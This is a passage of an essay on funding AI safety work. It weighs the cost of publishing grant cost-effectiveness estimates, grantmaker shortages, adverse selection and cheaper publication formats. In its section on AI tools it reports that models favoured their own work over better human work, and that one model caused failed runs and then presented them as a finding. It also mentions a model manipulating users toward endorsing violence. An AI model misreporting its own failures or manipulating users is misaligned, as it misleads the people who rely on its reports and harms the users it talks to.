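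Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. Unspent money might mean that the field needs more people running projects, in which case some grantmakers should switch to running them.

The disagreement comes partly from how much money there is per worker. A billion dollars a year spread over 1,400 people is more than $700,000 each, and the figure is higher if you exclude those who don't need grants. Coefficient can't easily spend that much on existing groups, so it has to help start new ones. Aaron Scher, another reader, therefore thought the value of more grantmakers depended mainly on whether this kind of active grantmaking works. He suspected it was very hard and hadn't seen enough evidence that it succeeds. Muehlhauser said Coefficient had been very successful with it but gave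 no success rate. The case for a shortage of grantmakers is fairly good if he is right, but much weaker if most of the new groups fail.

### Fifteen hundred applications

In June a rejected applicant posted an email from Coefficient saying that the round had drawn more than 1,500 applications. This seemed to conflict with the recruitment post, which said Coefficient had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. The applicant concluded that the bottleneck did not exist.

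The total alone doesn't show that, because the round covered biosecurity as well as AI, and most applicants may have known little about either. According to the email, the strongest candidates knew the field, proposed good projects and did well on a short assignment that tested their reasoning about uncertainty and expected value. If one applicant in 100 met Coefficient's standard, there were 15 qualified applicants across all the teams.

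Each empty post at Coefficient supposedly holds up $30 million in grants, yet Coefficient doesn't lower its hiring standard. Muehlhauser's main explanation was that managers' time is scarce too. But if a weaker recruit took up a quarter of the time of a manager who would otherwise move $30 million, that would delay $7.5 million of grants. The recruit would still be worth hiring if he or she moved only $10 million of equally good ones. The risk of bad grants is a better reason for caution. Hazell points out that a busy manager can't check a grantmaker's judgement as easily as a piece of research, so funders are slow to give new people authority over money.

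The standard doesn't require long experience, though. Alexander had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years of experience, but Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after university who, he said, had moved a great deal of money within 18 months. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, which other graduates might want to know before applying.

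Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have announced how many people it hired from the May round, but it kept recruiting. In July, its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised posts on a new team and said each new AI policy grantmaker would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. It was also offering $5,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire, and by August it wanted several recruiters, including headhunters. This suggests it did want more staff, but not that it was right to turn away so many applicants.

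### What 5,000 hours would cost

The cost of publishing estimates depends on a few assumptions. Suppose funders make 250 large grants a year averaging $4 million, which comes to $1 billion. Each estimate takes 20 hours, including checks and the grantee's comments, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year:

250 × 20 hours = 5,000 hours

5,000 hours ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2.8 staff-years

If grantmakers do all the work, and each would otherwise award $30 million a year, making the estimates delays about $84 million of grants, or 8% of the total. For a single $4 million grant, spending 20 hours of a grantmaker's time on the estimate delays about $330,000 of other grants.

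The 20 hours are a guess. Sempere's group spent three to five hours per grant but didn't have to clear anything with the grantees. The $30 million comes from a recruitment post, and Austin Chen calculated in a reply to Hazell that the average grantmaker was responsible for only about $10 million a year. Hazell spent about a third of his time on work other than grants. If the time for estimates came only out of grant work, each person would have only 1,200 hours to take it from, so the delay would be longer.

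| Assumption changed | Grantmaker-years displaced | Grants delayed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | $84 million |
| 5 hours per estimate | 0.7 | $21 million |
| $10 million per grantmaker | 2.8 | $28 million |
| $100 million per grantmaker | 2.8 | $280 million |
| Estimates displace only time spent on grants | 4.2 | $125 million |

A delayed grant still happens, so the loss is smaller than the sums in the table. If a grant loses a fifth of its value when it is delayed by a year, delaying $84 million is equivalent to cancelling about $17 million of grants. Someone who expects the decisive years for AI to come very soon would use a higher fraction. Sensible staff would postpone their least promising grants first, which would reduce the loss. But if the estimates took time from active grantmaking, less money would be delayed, and the field might go without a new organisation that nobody else would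 have started.

GiveWell says its researchers spend more than 70,000 hours a year reviewing evidence and investigating programmes to direct hundreds of millions of dollars. The 5,000 hours would be about 7% of that time. The work would be much cruder than GiveWell's, but it would cover a larger sum of money.

### Finding people outside the usual pool

The cost falls sharply if someone other than a grantmaker does most of the work. Green-Lowe suggests that medium-sized donors hire an experienced analyst, who could write criteria and manage one grant round in about three months for roughly $50,000. At that rate, 5,000 hours would cost about $560,000, less than 0.06% of the $1 billion. Grantmakers would still have to brief the analysts and check their work. If that took four hours per grant, it would take 1,000 hours of their time and delay about $17 million of grants, a fifth of the original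 figure.

Hiring an analyst is harder to justify for a small donor. Green-Lowe thinks it could start to make sense for somebody giving as little as $100,000, if it led to a grant that did twice as much good per dollar. But the analyst would cost half the money, so the donor would only break even, with the remaining $50,000 doing as much good as the full $100,000 would have done without an analyst. Sharing the analyst with two friends would be much more attractive.

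He also proposes that large funders pay for written scoring criteria out of their overhead. Foundations typically spend 11% to 15% of what they give on administration, he says, and a twentieth of that would have given Open Philanthropy at least $600,000 a year for AI governance alone, enough for a couple of full-time staff. This would also roughly cover the contract analysts. Finding the money is easier than hiring, because funders that can't fill their existing posts might struggle to fill these too. Green-Lowe suggests recruiting from traditional foundations. When he checked the AI safety grantmaking staff of five funders, he found none who had been a grantmaker at one. People from these foundations would know how to run a fair process and write down reasons, but they would need help with the inputs about AI.

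Peter Slattery, replying to lukeprog, suggested recruiting people with strong forecasting records. They would suit some parts of an estimate much better than others. A good forecaster can put a probability on two companies letting an auditor test their models by 2028, but may have no idea how much that would lower the risk of AI takeover.

Some other fields usually rely on part-time reviewers. One reader mentioned space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and outside specialists help to assess them. But in AI safety, most people who know enough to review a grant also know the applicant or compete with them. Part-time reviewers also have limited time. Most managers at the Long-Term Future Fund had demanding day jobs, and they fell behind when applications rose.

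Slattery would have people start part-time by making very small grants, and give those who did well larger budgets and perhaps a full-time post. Beginners could start with estimates instead, which would be less risky because a bad estimate doesn't move any money unless somebody acts on it. Coefficient already has possible recruits in the applicants who did well on its assignment but didn't get a job. It could pay some of them to estimate the cost-effectiveness of grants it has already made, and compare their work with that of its own staff.

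Training courses would take longer to help. In May 2026 Sophie Kim was looking for grantmakers to act as mentors and to help create a course with BlueDot, which teaches people about AI safety. Former grantmakers could do some of the teaching, but if working grantmakers did it, the shortage would get slightly worse at first.

In global health, Coefficient Giving already separates some of this work from grantmaking. In spring 2026 it advertised for research fellows whose duties included cost-effectiveness analysis, expert interviews and evaluating Coefficient's own impact. A similar team of two or three people could do the 5,000 hours of work for AI safety, with grantmakers answering their questions.

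Funders could also save time by investigating grants less thoroughly, as one reader of the lukeprog post proposed. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already less rigorous than a year earlier. A short calculation would probably be a better use of the last few hours of an investigation than more reading, but a funder that has just reduced its vetting may not want to add a step.

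### What AI models can take over

AI models are now good forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with outstanding forecasting records.

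But a funder shouldn't ask just any bot. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points. The questions also had answers that could be checked within months, such as how many cars a company would sell. Parts of a grant estimate can be checked in the same way, including whether a bill will pass or a group will hire a director, but no tournament can score a forecast of how many micro-dooms a working auditor averts.

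Making an estimate also involves deciding what to model, and AI models are less reliable at this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also tended to favor their own work over better work by people, so a funder shouldn't let a model choose between its own draft and a grantmaker's.

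In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. The paper illustrates the kind of mistake to expect with a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text other models could produce that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A model estimating a grant could similarly find nothing about a group online and conclude that the group had achieved nothing. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and Epoch has already given them part of one such task, making basic charts.

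GiveWell's experience is the closest to what AI safety funders would need. GiveWell says it has developed an AI model that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models under human supervision, which has freed staff from some tedious checking. A similar tool might well have caught the extra 50% in Sempere's GovAI estimate.

GiveWell has had less success with using AI to criticise its reasoning. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a method in which one model summarises recent studies in 15 to 20 pages. Another reads the summary alongside GiveWell's own documents, lists 20 to 30 possible criticisms, removes those GiveWell has already dealt with and keeps the 15 that seem most novel and important. According to *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, only about 15% to 30% of the criticisms proved useful, and the model's own quantitative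 estimates were unreliable. The essay attributes these problems to GiveWell's reliance on a single long prompt and presents a six-stage checker built from GiveWell's public reports and spreadsheets as an alternative.

Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, said people spent about 75 minutes reviewing the original method's output for each programme. If a run produces 15 criticisms, that is roughly 15 to 35 minutes of review for each useful one. He thought the method was worth the time for subjects GiveWell had studied little, such as syphilis treatment, but not yet for bed nets. He expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026.

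As with syphilis treatment, few people have studied any AI safety grant closely. But if a grant would set up a new auditor, a model would have no literature on that auditor to summarise. It would have to work from the application and the grantmaker's notes, and the funder would have to keep anything told in confidence out of the published version.

An AI model could still draft the spreadsheet, look for base rates, check the units and list costs the estimator left out. If this cut the time per estimate from 20 hours to eight, which is a guess, the 250 estimates would take 1.1 staff-years and delay about $33 million of grants. Much of the remaining time would be spent talking to the grantee and deciding how much the project would lower the risk if it worked.

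## What publication could change, and ways to publish at low cost

Even when AI models draft the estimates, producing one for every large grant takes time from people funders struggle to hire. Publishing them is worth that time only if somebody acts differently as a result, for example by choosing a better grant or fixing a mistake.

### How readers could improve decisions

Fixing mistakes is the benefit of publication with the most evidence. GiveWell has revised its estimates many times after public feedback, and the creators in the YouTube study found large errors in the study's data within days. But GiveWell recommends the same charities year after year, so it can use a correction in its next recommendation. If a funder publishes its estimate for the invented auditor after paying the $5 million, a correction can only help it decide whether to renew the grant or fund another auditor.

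One commenter on Grilo's count suggested that funders publish small analyses of specific proposals, or parts of them, before each decision. For example, a funder considering a grant to the auditor could publicly ask how often an outsider's tests have made a company delay a release. The funder wouldn't have to name the applicant, and an answer could still change the grant.

Another reader pointed out that an error in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than one in a 30-page analysis, because only the most important facts get into the summary. That is a good reason to publish something short, but few people will check it. In the same discussion, Linch Zhang said his posts about EA Funds got roughly 1,000 to 5,000 views each, and he thought a third to a half of those were real reads. Hardly any of those readers would know whether AI companies are likely to let a new auditor in.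 The applicant and its competitors are the most likely to know, but both have a stake in the answer.

Estimates can also show funders why they disagree. Suppose one funder rates the auditor at 8x and another at 1x. If they compare inputs, they may find they differ only on whether companies would cooperate, which a few phone calls could settle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets part of this benefit without estimates. Its recommenders vote on which topics to discuss first, discuss their evaluations and then update their ratings. Lightcone Commons records its evaluators' debates so that funders can judge whom to trust. But a ranking shows only that two evaluators disagree, so they have to talk to find out why.

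Published estimates could show applicants what funders want. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, needed money urgently in 2025 and regretted missing the chance to respond to Open Philanthropy's doubts. Four regrantors on Manifund gave it $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, who explained in one sentence that hands-on experimentation was probably the best kind of outreach and that Apart did it well. Apart could learn from this what one supporter valued, but not what had discouraged other funders.

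Outsiders could also check a funder's forecasts against what happened. One reader of lukeprog's recruitment post thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and wanted public reflection on what had gone wrong. Without an estimate written at the time, it is hard to tell whether staff misjudged the company or took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

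Scoring a grant is harder than scoring a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant to change how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but a rival proposal that opponents had put forward to sabotage it unexpectedly passed. Seattle therefore got a new voting method, though it isn't clear whether it is a better one. A forecast that the original proposal would pass was wrong, but the grant may have done some good.

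Funders can avoid some of this confusion by saying in advance what would count as success. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a look back at Manifund's grants, discusses $143,200 that four regrantors gave to DevInterp, a research programme on how AI models develop during training. The review counts this funding as a success if the researchers learned whether their approach was viable, even if they produced no major results. That test is sensible for exploratory work, but a funder should write it down before paying, because almost any project can pass a test chosen afterwards.

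### What it means when nobody has funded a project

When a promising research group has no large funder, a donor can't tell whether large funders turned it down or never looked at it. Better-informed funders have already turned down many of the groups still asking for money, a problem called adverse selection.

Linch Zhang (2023) described the problem from the Long-Term Future Fund's side in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. He wrote that if existing funders haven't funded a fairly well-known project, there is a good chance they have already evaluated it and decided against it, sometimes for sensitive private reasons. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* adds a related problem, the winner's curse, in which rating a project more highly than your peers do is evidence that you have overrated it.

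A hypothetical example shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose 100 groups look equally promising to a donor, and half of them are good. A large funder has reviewed 60, of which 30 are good, and it decides correctly four times out of five. It therefore funds 24 good groups and six bad ones, and turns down six good groups and 24 bad ones. It hasn't reviewed the other 40, half of which are good.

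| What the donor knows about a group | Number of groups | Good groups | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no grant from the large funder | 70 | 26 | 37% |
| The funder reviewed it and said no | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| The funder hasn't reviewed it | 40 | 20 | 50% |

A donor who wants at least a 40% chance of supporting a good group would give to none of the 70. If the funder disclosed only which groups it had reviewed, the donor could support the 40 still waiting for review, and half of that money would go to good groups.

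A group's lack of funding is weaker evidence against it when the funder has had time to review fewer groups. If the funder had reviewed only 20 groups, 47% of the unfunded ones would be good. So if Muehlhauser is right that Coefficient has far more money than staff time, other donors have less reason to worry about adverse selection than they did when staff could look at most applicants.

Funders also turn down good projects they have looked at. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications, to projects of many kinds. Scott Alexander told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas. He said his team rejected some because it couldn't evaluate the idea deeply enough to feel comfortable, had a conflict of interest or had run out of money. Another donor who treated all 612 rejections as bad reviews would be mistaken.

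In his reply to Alexander about Coefficient's grantees, Muehlhauser gives four main reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks is doing well can still have a funding gap. Each reason calls for a different response from other donors.

| Why the group still needs money | What another donor could do |
|---|---|
| It wants funders besides Coefficient | Give, since money from elsewhere is what it lacks |
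| More money would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar | Give only if the donor's own bar is lower |
| It found uses for more money soon after its last grant | Check the new plans, since Coefficient already liked the old ones |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant | Investigate it, or cover its costs while it waits |

He added that a group may look short of money even though it has just won a large grant that few people have heard about.

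Larks, the former charity reviewer, suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take a sentence per group and wouldn't require an estimate. Publishing the reasons would be riskier, because if Coefficient gave one for every group except those it distrusted, readers would soon realize that a blank meant distrust. Sharing them with only one other funder avoids most of that problem, and that funder could ask about the blanks in private.

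Nottingham proposed an even quicker signal in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*. Experts would react to a project on Manifund with one click, choosing from labels such as "Right idea, wrong team". They could stay anonymous, and the totals might be visible only to donors or the group running the project. Donors would learn more from even a few reactions than from none. But the field has so few experts that some of those reacting would be the group's competitors, so the site would have to check who they were.

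Donors can answer some of these questions from public records, without help from funders. One of the five groups that Alexander thought could use another $10 million was the Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in its Trace database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million from 11 funders, 89% of it from Coefficient. So Coefficient hasn't passed Tarbell over, and a donor might guess that Tarbell would like to depend on it less. The page also reprints a review from November 2025 that rates Tarbell's need for funds as high, but Tarbell has received at least one grant since then, and the page doesn't show whether the need remains. Trace also has no record of rejections, because it draws on public sources.

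Donors should worry more about adverse selection when a bad grant could do harm, for example by funding a careless auditor, because other funders' private reasons for rejecting a group then matter much more. If a bad grant would only waste money, a donor looking for rare, very large successes can accept a one-in-five chance of backing a good group.

### How much better the grants would have to be

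Estimates delay other grants, so they have to improve decisions enough to make up for it. If grantmakers spend 20 hours on each of 250 large grants, and each would otherwise move $30 million a year, they put off about $84 million of grants by a year. Suppose a grant loses 30% of its value when it is delayed that long:

$84 million × 30% ≈ $25 million

A loss of about $25 million is 2.5% of a $1 billion portfolio, so the estimates break even if they make the year's grants about 2.5% more valuable. If each grantmaker would otherwise direct $100 million in grants, the loss is $84 million and the estimates would have to make the year's grants 8.4% more valuable.

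Nearly every input is a guess, including the number of grants, the hours per grant and the loss from delay. The table shows how the required improvement changes with these guesses. It assumes $30 million per grantmaker unless otherwise stated. The $30 million and $100 million figures come from lukeprog's recruitment post.

| Who does the work | Grants delayed | Improvement needed if delay costs 20% | Improvement needed if delay costs 30% |
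|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers who each move $10 million | $28 million | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Grantmakers who each move $30 million | $84 million | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Grantmakers who each move $100 million | $280 million | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Grantmakers using AI drafts, at eight hours per grant | $33 million | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Contract analysts, with four hours of a grantmaker's time per grant | $17 million | 0.4% | 0.6% |

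The last row includes the analysts' pay of about $560,000.

To gain 2.5% more value, or $25 million, funders would have to move $25 million from projects at the funding bar to projects twice as good. At $4 million per grant, that is about six of the 250 grants. This assumes that the delayed grants were also close to the bar. If they were three times as good as projects at the bar, funders would have to redirect about 19 grants.

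Finding six such grants seems achievable. Under the narrow prior used for the auditor, a tenfold gap between two raw estimates implies that one grant is about twice as good as the other, and gaps that large are common when funders compare different kinds of work. But in the 8.4% case, funders would have to improve 21 grants, or one in 12, which is a lot to expect from rough calculations, especially if staff already have good instincts about which applicants are weak.

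Most of this gain would come from making the estimates, even if nobody published them. Suppose five of the 20 hours are spent on publication, which includes removing confidential details, hearing from the grantee and answering readers. Those hours delay $21 million of grants and lose about $6 million in value. To make up for this loss, publication by itself has to improve the portfolio by only 0.6%, which is equivalent to making one or two grants twice as good.

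Improving small donors' grants probably wouldn't produce even that much benefit. Lightcone Commons expected its funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. If Coefficient's published estimates made a $20 million round 10% better, the gain would be $2 million, a third of what publication costs. Green-Lowe thinks clearer standards might have stopped his own unsuitable project. Stopping one such $2 million project a year would save at most another $2 million. The rest of the benefit would have to come from corrections to the large funders' own grants, or from new donors with hundreds of millions to give.

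### How publication could make grants worse

If funders publish what they count, grantees have a reason to produce more of it even when it does no good. A grantmaker told Green-Lowe that lobbying groups scored on how many meetings they hold with Congress might book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

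Green-Lowe accepts that this could happen but thinks it would do much less damage than having no published criteria. Funders could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total score if it looked wrong. Restaurant owners know in advance that inspectors will check whether they wash the dishes, and washing them still makes the food safer. He thinks few groups would find it worth gaming a five-page scoring guide to win $1 million, although a one-page checklist would be far too weak for a billion-dollar grant.

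The restaurant comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is. Clean dishes are a large part of what an inspector wants, whereas a meeting matters only if it changes what a legislator does, and people will disagree about whether it did. A cost-effectiveness estimate is harder to game than a count of meetings, because an applicant can't simply produce micro-dooms. But an applicant can try to game the estimate's inputs. The invented auditor counts as working if two companies delay or change a release because of its findings, so it could pass by asking each company for a trivial change. The funder could keep the exact test private until the grant ends, but honest applicants would then have less to aim at.

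Published figures can also look more certain than they are. The estimate for the auditor is 8.3x, and the true value has an even chance of falling outside the range from 1.7x to 41x. A newspaper or a busy donor will copy the 8.3x and leave out the range. A funder could publish only the range, or round the estimate to "somewhere around 10x". Readers would then find it harder to rank the auditor above a grant estimated at 7x, but the estimates can't support that ranking anyway.

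Donors may also concentrate on work that is easy to measure. Founders Pledge usually explained its grants in one sentence in early 2024, according to Grilo, but has since published fuller explanations for some AI grants. It justified a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI by citing the group's work on Google's Gemini. FAR.AI had shown that Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. A group working on the theory of controlling future systems has no comparable figure, so donors who read both explanations will probably prefer FAR.AI.

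The correction for the optimizer's curse adds to this pressure, because it reduces uncertain estimates the most. This is sometimes appropriate, since many speculative projects are worse than they look. But a funder that has good reasons to think theoretical work is valuable could give it a separate budget and compare those grants only with each other.

### Formats that cost less

Funders can publish something between a full spreadsheet and a single sentence. The table compares some easier formats and shows which benefits of the full spreadsheet each one keeps.

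| Format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One-page template for grants above $1 million | Inputs to correct, reasons for donors and forecasts to score | Details that don't fit on a page |
| Ranges instead of single figures | The same, with less false precision | Fine rankings |
| Release after a delay, with secrets removed | Forecasts to score and lessons for later grants | Help for current donors and applicants |
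| Shared table of common inputs | Correction of guesses that affect many grants | Anything about a particular grant |
| Applications published with consent | Material for outsiders' own estimates | The funder's judgement |
| Outside reviewers under confidentiality | Correction of errors, including in secret material | Reasons for other donors and applicants |
| Evaluations shared only among funders | Frank reasons for other donors | Public correction and guidance for applicants |
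| Fictional grants near the funding bar | A sense of what the funder will support | Errors to correct and forecasts to score |

Of these options, a one-page template keeps the most information. It could give an auditor the date, the amount, the definition of "works", a range for each input, a separate line for the chance of harm, and when staff will check the result. If staff have already made the calculation, filling in the page might take an hour. At that rate, filling in pages for 250 grants would delay only about $4 million in other grants.

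Smaller funders already vary the length of their explanations in this way. In its *December 2021* report, the Long-Term Future Fund promised one-sentence summaries for most grants and more for the large or unusually interesting ones, because the number of grants had grown faster than the time its managers had. In 2024, Grilo counted 1,058 words in total in the fund's longer explanations of two grants that Linch Zhang had evaluated, or about a page each. Grilo had asked for similar explanations of more grants, but Zhang replied that he didn't want to write 500 to 1,000 pages a year. With a threshold of $1 million, the whole field would have to write only about 250 pages.

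Delayed publication suits grants for political work. Two years after a vote on a bill, opponents have little to gain from knowing how a funder rated the bill's chances, but readers can still compare the forecast with the result. The funder should set the release date when it makes the grant, because otherwise it may be tempted to publish only the forecasts that came true.

A shared table of inputs is probably the improvement that would take the least work per grant. It would list values that appear in many estimates, such as the probability of takeover, the value of a year of a good researcher's time and the loss from a year's delay. Funders wouldn't have to agree on these values, since each could have its own column. Even 200 hours a year spent on the table would be only 4% of the 5,000 hours needed for individual estimates. The table would also contain no information about grantees.

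One of Grilo's readers thought that publishing sections of applications would take funders essentially no extra work. But applicants would have to agree, and those who refused would attract attention. A funder could reduce this problem by asking every applicant for a short public summary along with a private application. Applicants would use the summary to promote their projects. An outsider could learn from it what the auditor plans to do and what it costs, but would need a separate source for the chance of success.

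Outside reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements can see the private material too. Giving What We Can found serious errors in the work of Founders Pledge's global health fund after checking only three of its calculations. An AI safety funder could let a reviewer choose 25 of its 250 large grants at random and check their estimates, then publish how many had errors large enough to change the decision. At ten hours per grant, this would take the reviewer 250 hours. It may be the best choice for a funder that can't publish individual estimates, because donors would learn how reliable the estimates are without seeing them.

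Lightcone Commons lets evaluators choose who sees each evaluation but encourages them to show it to every participating funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, suggests that a new funder set aside about ten hours to read evaluations and decide whom to trust, compared with about 50 hours to study applications and choose projects directly. He has an interest in recruiting funders, but if he is roughly right, sharing saves each of them about a week of work. He also expects evaluators to limit access more often if the number of funders grows large, so the evaluations that every funder can see may become less frank as a system like this grows.

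The platform's evaluators earn 2% of the money funders give on their advice, or $400,000 if funders give $20 million. At the same rate, evaluating $1 billion of grants would cost $20 million, although the platform lowers its fees for large funders. The contract analysts in the break-even table would cost about $560,000. Paying evaluators a share of the money also rewards them for persuading funders, who may prefer a confident recommendation to an honest account of what could go wrong.

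Fictional examples take little work to publish and embarrass nobody. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund made up representative projects to show donors what the fund would support at different budgets. They later published *The grant decision boundary*, a list of disguised projects that they had narrowly accepted or rejected. Green-Lowe noticed that most of the 20 made-up projects involved academic-style research and that none seemed to be direct political advocacy. A lobbying group could have learned from these examples, before applying, that its chances were poor.

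### What grantmaking.ai has tried

grantmaking.ai has gone further than other AI safety funding projects in making applications public, though its grants are far below $1 million. When Brooks announced it in April 2026, he promised that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public. By the time *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* appeared in June, applications would be "mostly public", with some sensitive details kept private. The site also allows private comments, which funders can ask to see. Even a project founded on openness found that it needed some privacy.

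The round's three reviewers were Gavin Leech, a researcher; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, of the YouTube study. They aimed to decide by 28 July, within about a month of the announcement. The team set aside $100,000 of the $1 million for the best commenters to give away. Grantees had to publish brief quarterly updates while their projects lasted, so outsiders will be able to compare the updates with the original applications.

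The applications have already been useful beyond the round. Lightcone Commons imported recent ones from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so its evaluators could consider those projects without asking applicants to write new applications. This benefit of publishing applications didn't depend on anyone estimating cost-effectiveness.

It is harder to tell whether public discussion leads to better grants. One reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or defer to well-known names, and suggested collecting their views privately before showing them the discussion. Comparing their views before and after would have shown how often they changed their minds. The team had considered hiding each reviewer's private scores from the others but decided against it for this round. As a result, if all three reviewers like a project, a donor can't be sure whether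 they reached that view independently or two of them were influenced by the third.

Brooks had already listed related risks when a reader asked about them. He mentioned poor reviews that steer money to harmful projects, public criticism that hurts people, and applicants who treat the site as a popularity contest. He thought they were manageable and was considering showing negative comments only to verified funders. That would protect applicants, but a donor who saw only the public page would read the praise without the criticism, and would again have to guess why other funders hadn't funded the project.

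If the first round went well, the team hoped to give away about $1 million a month. With grants of up to $50,000, that would be at least 240 grants a year, about as many as the large grants in the break-even calculation but with roughly a hundredth of the money. Grants this small wouldn't justify 20-hour estimates, but a commenter's rough guess in a shared unit might take ten minutes. After a year or two, the grantees' quarterly updates would show which commenters had guessed well, and funders looking for people to estimate the $4 million grants could start with those commenters.
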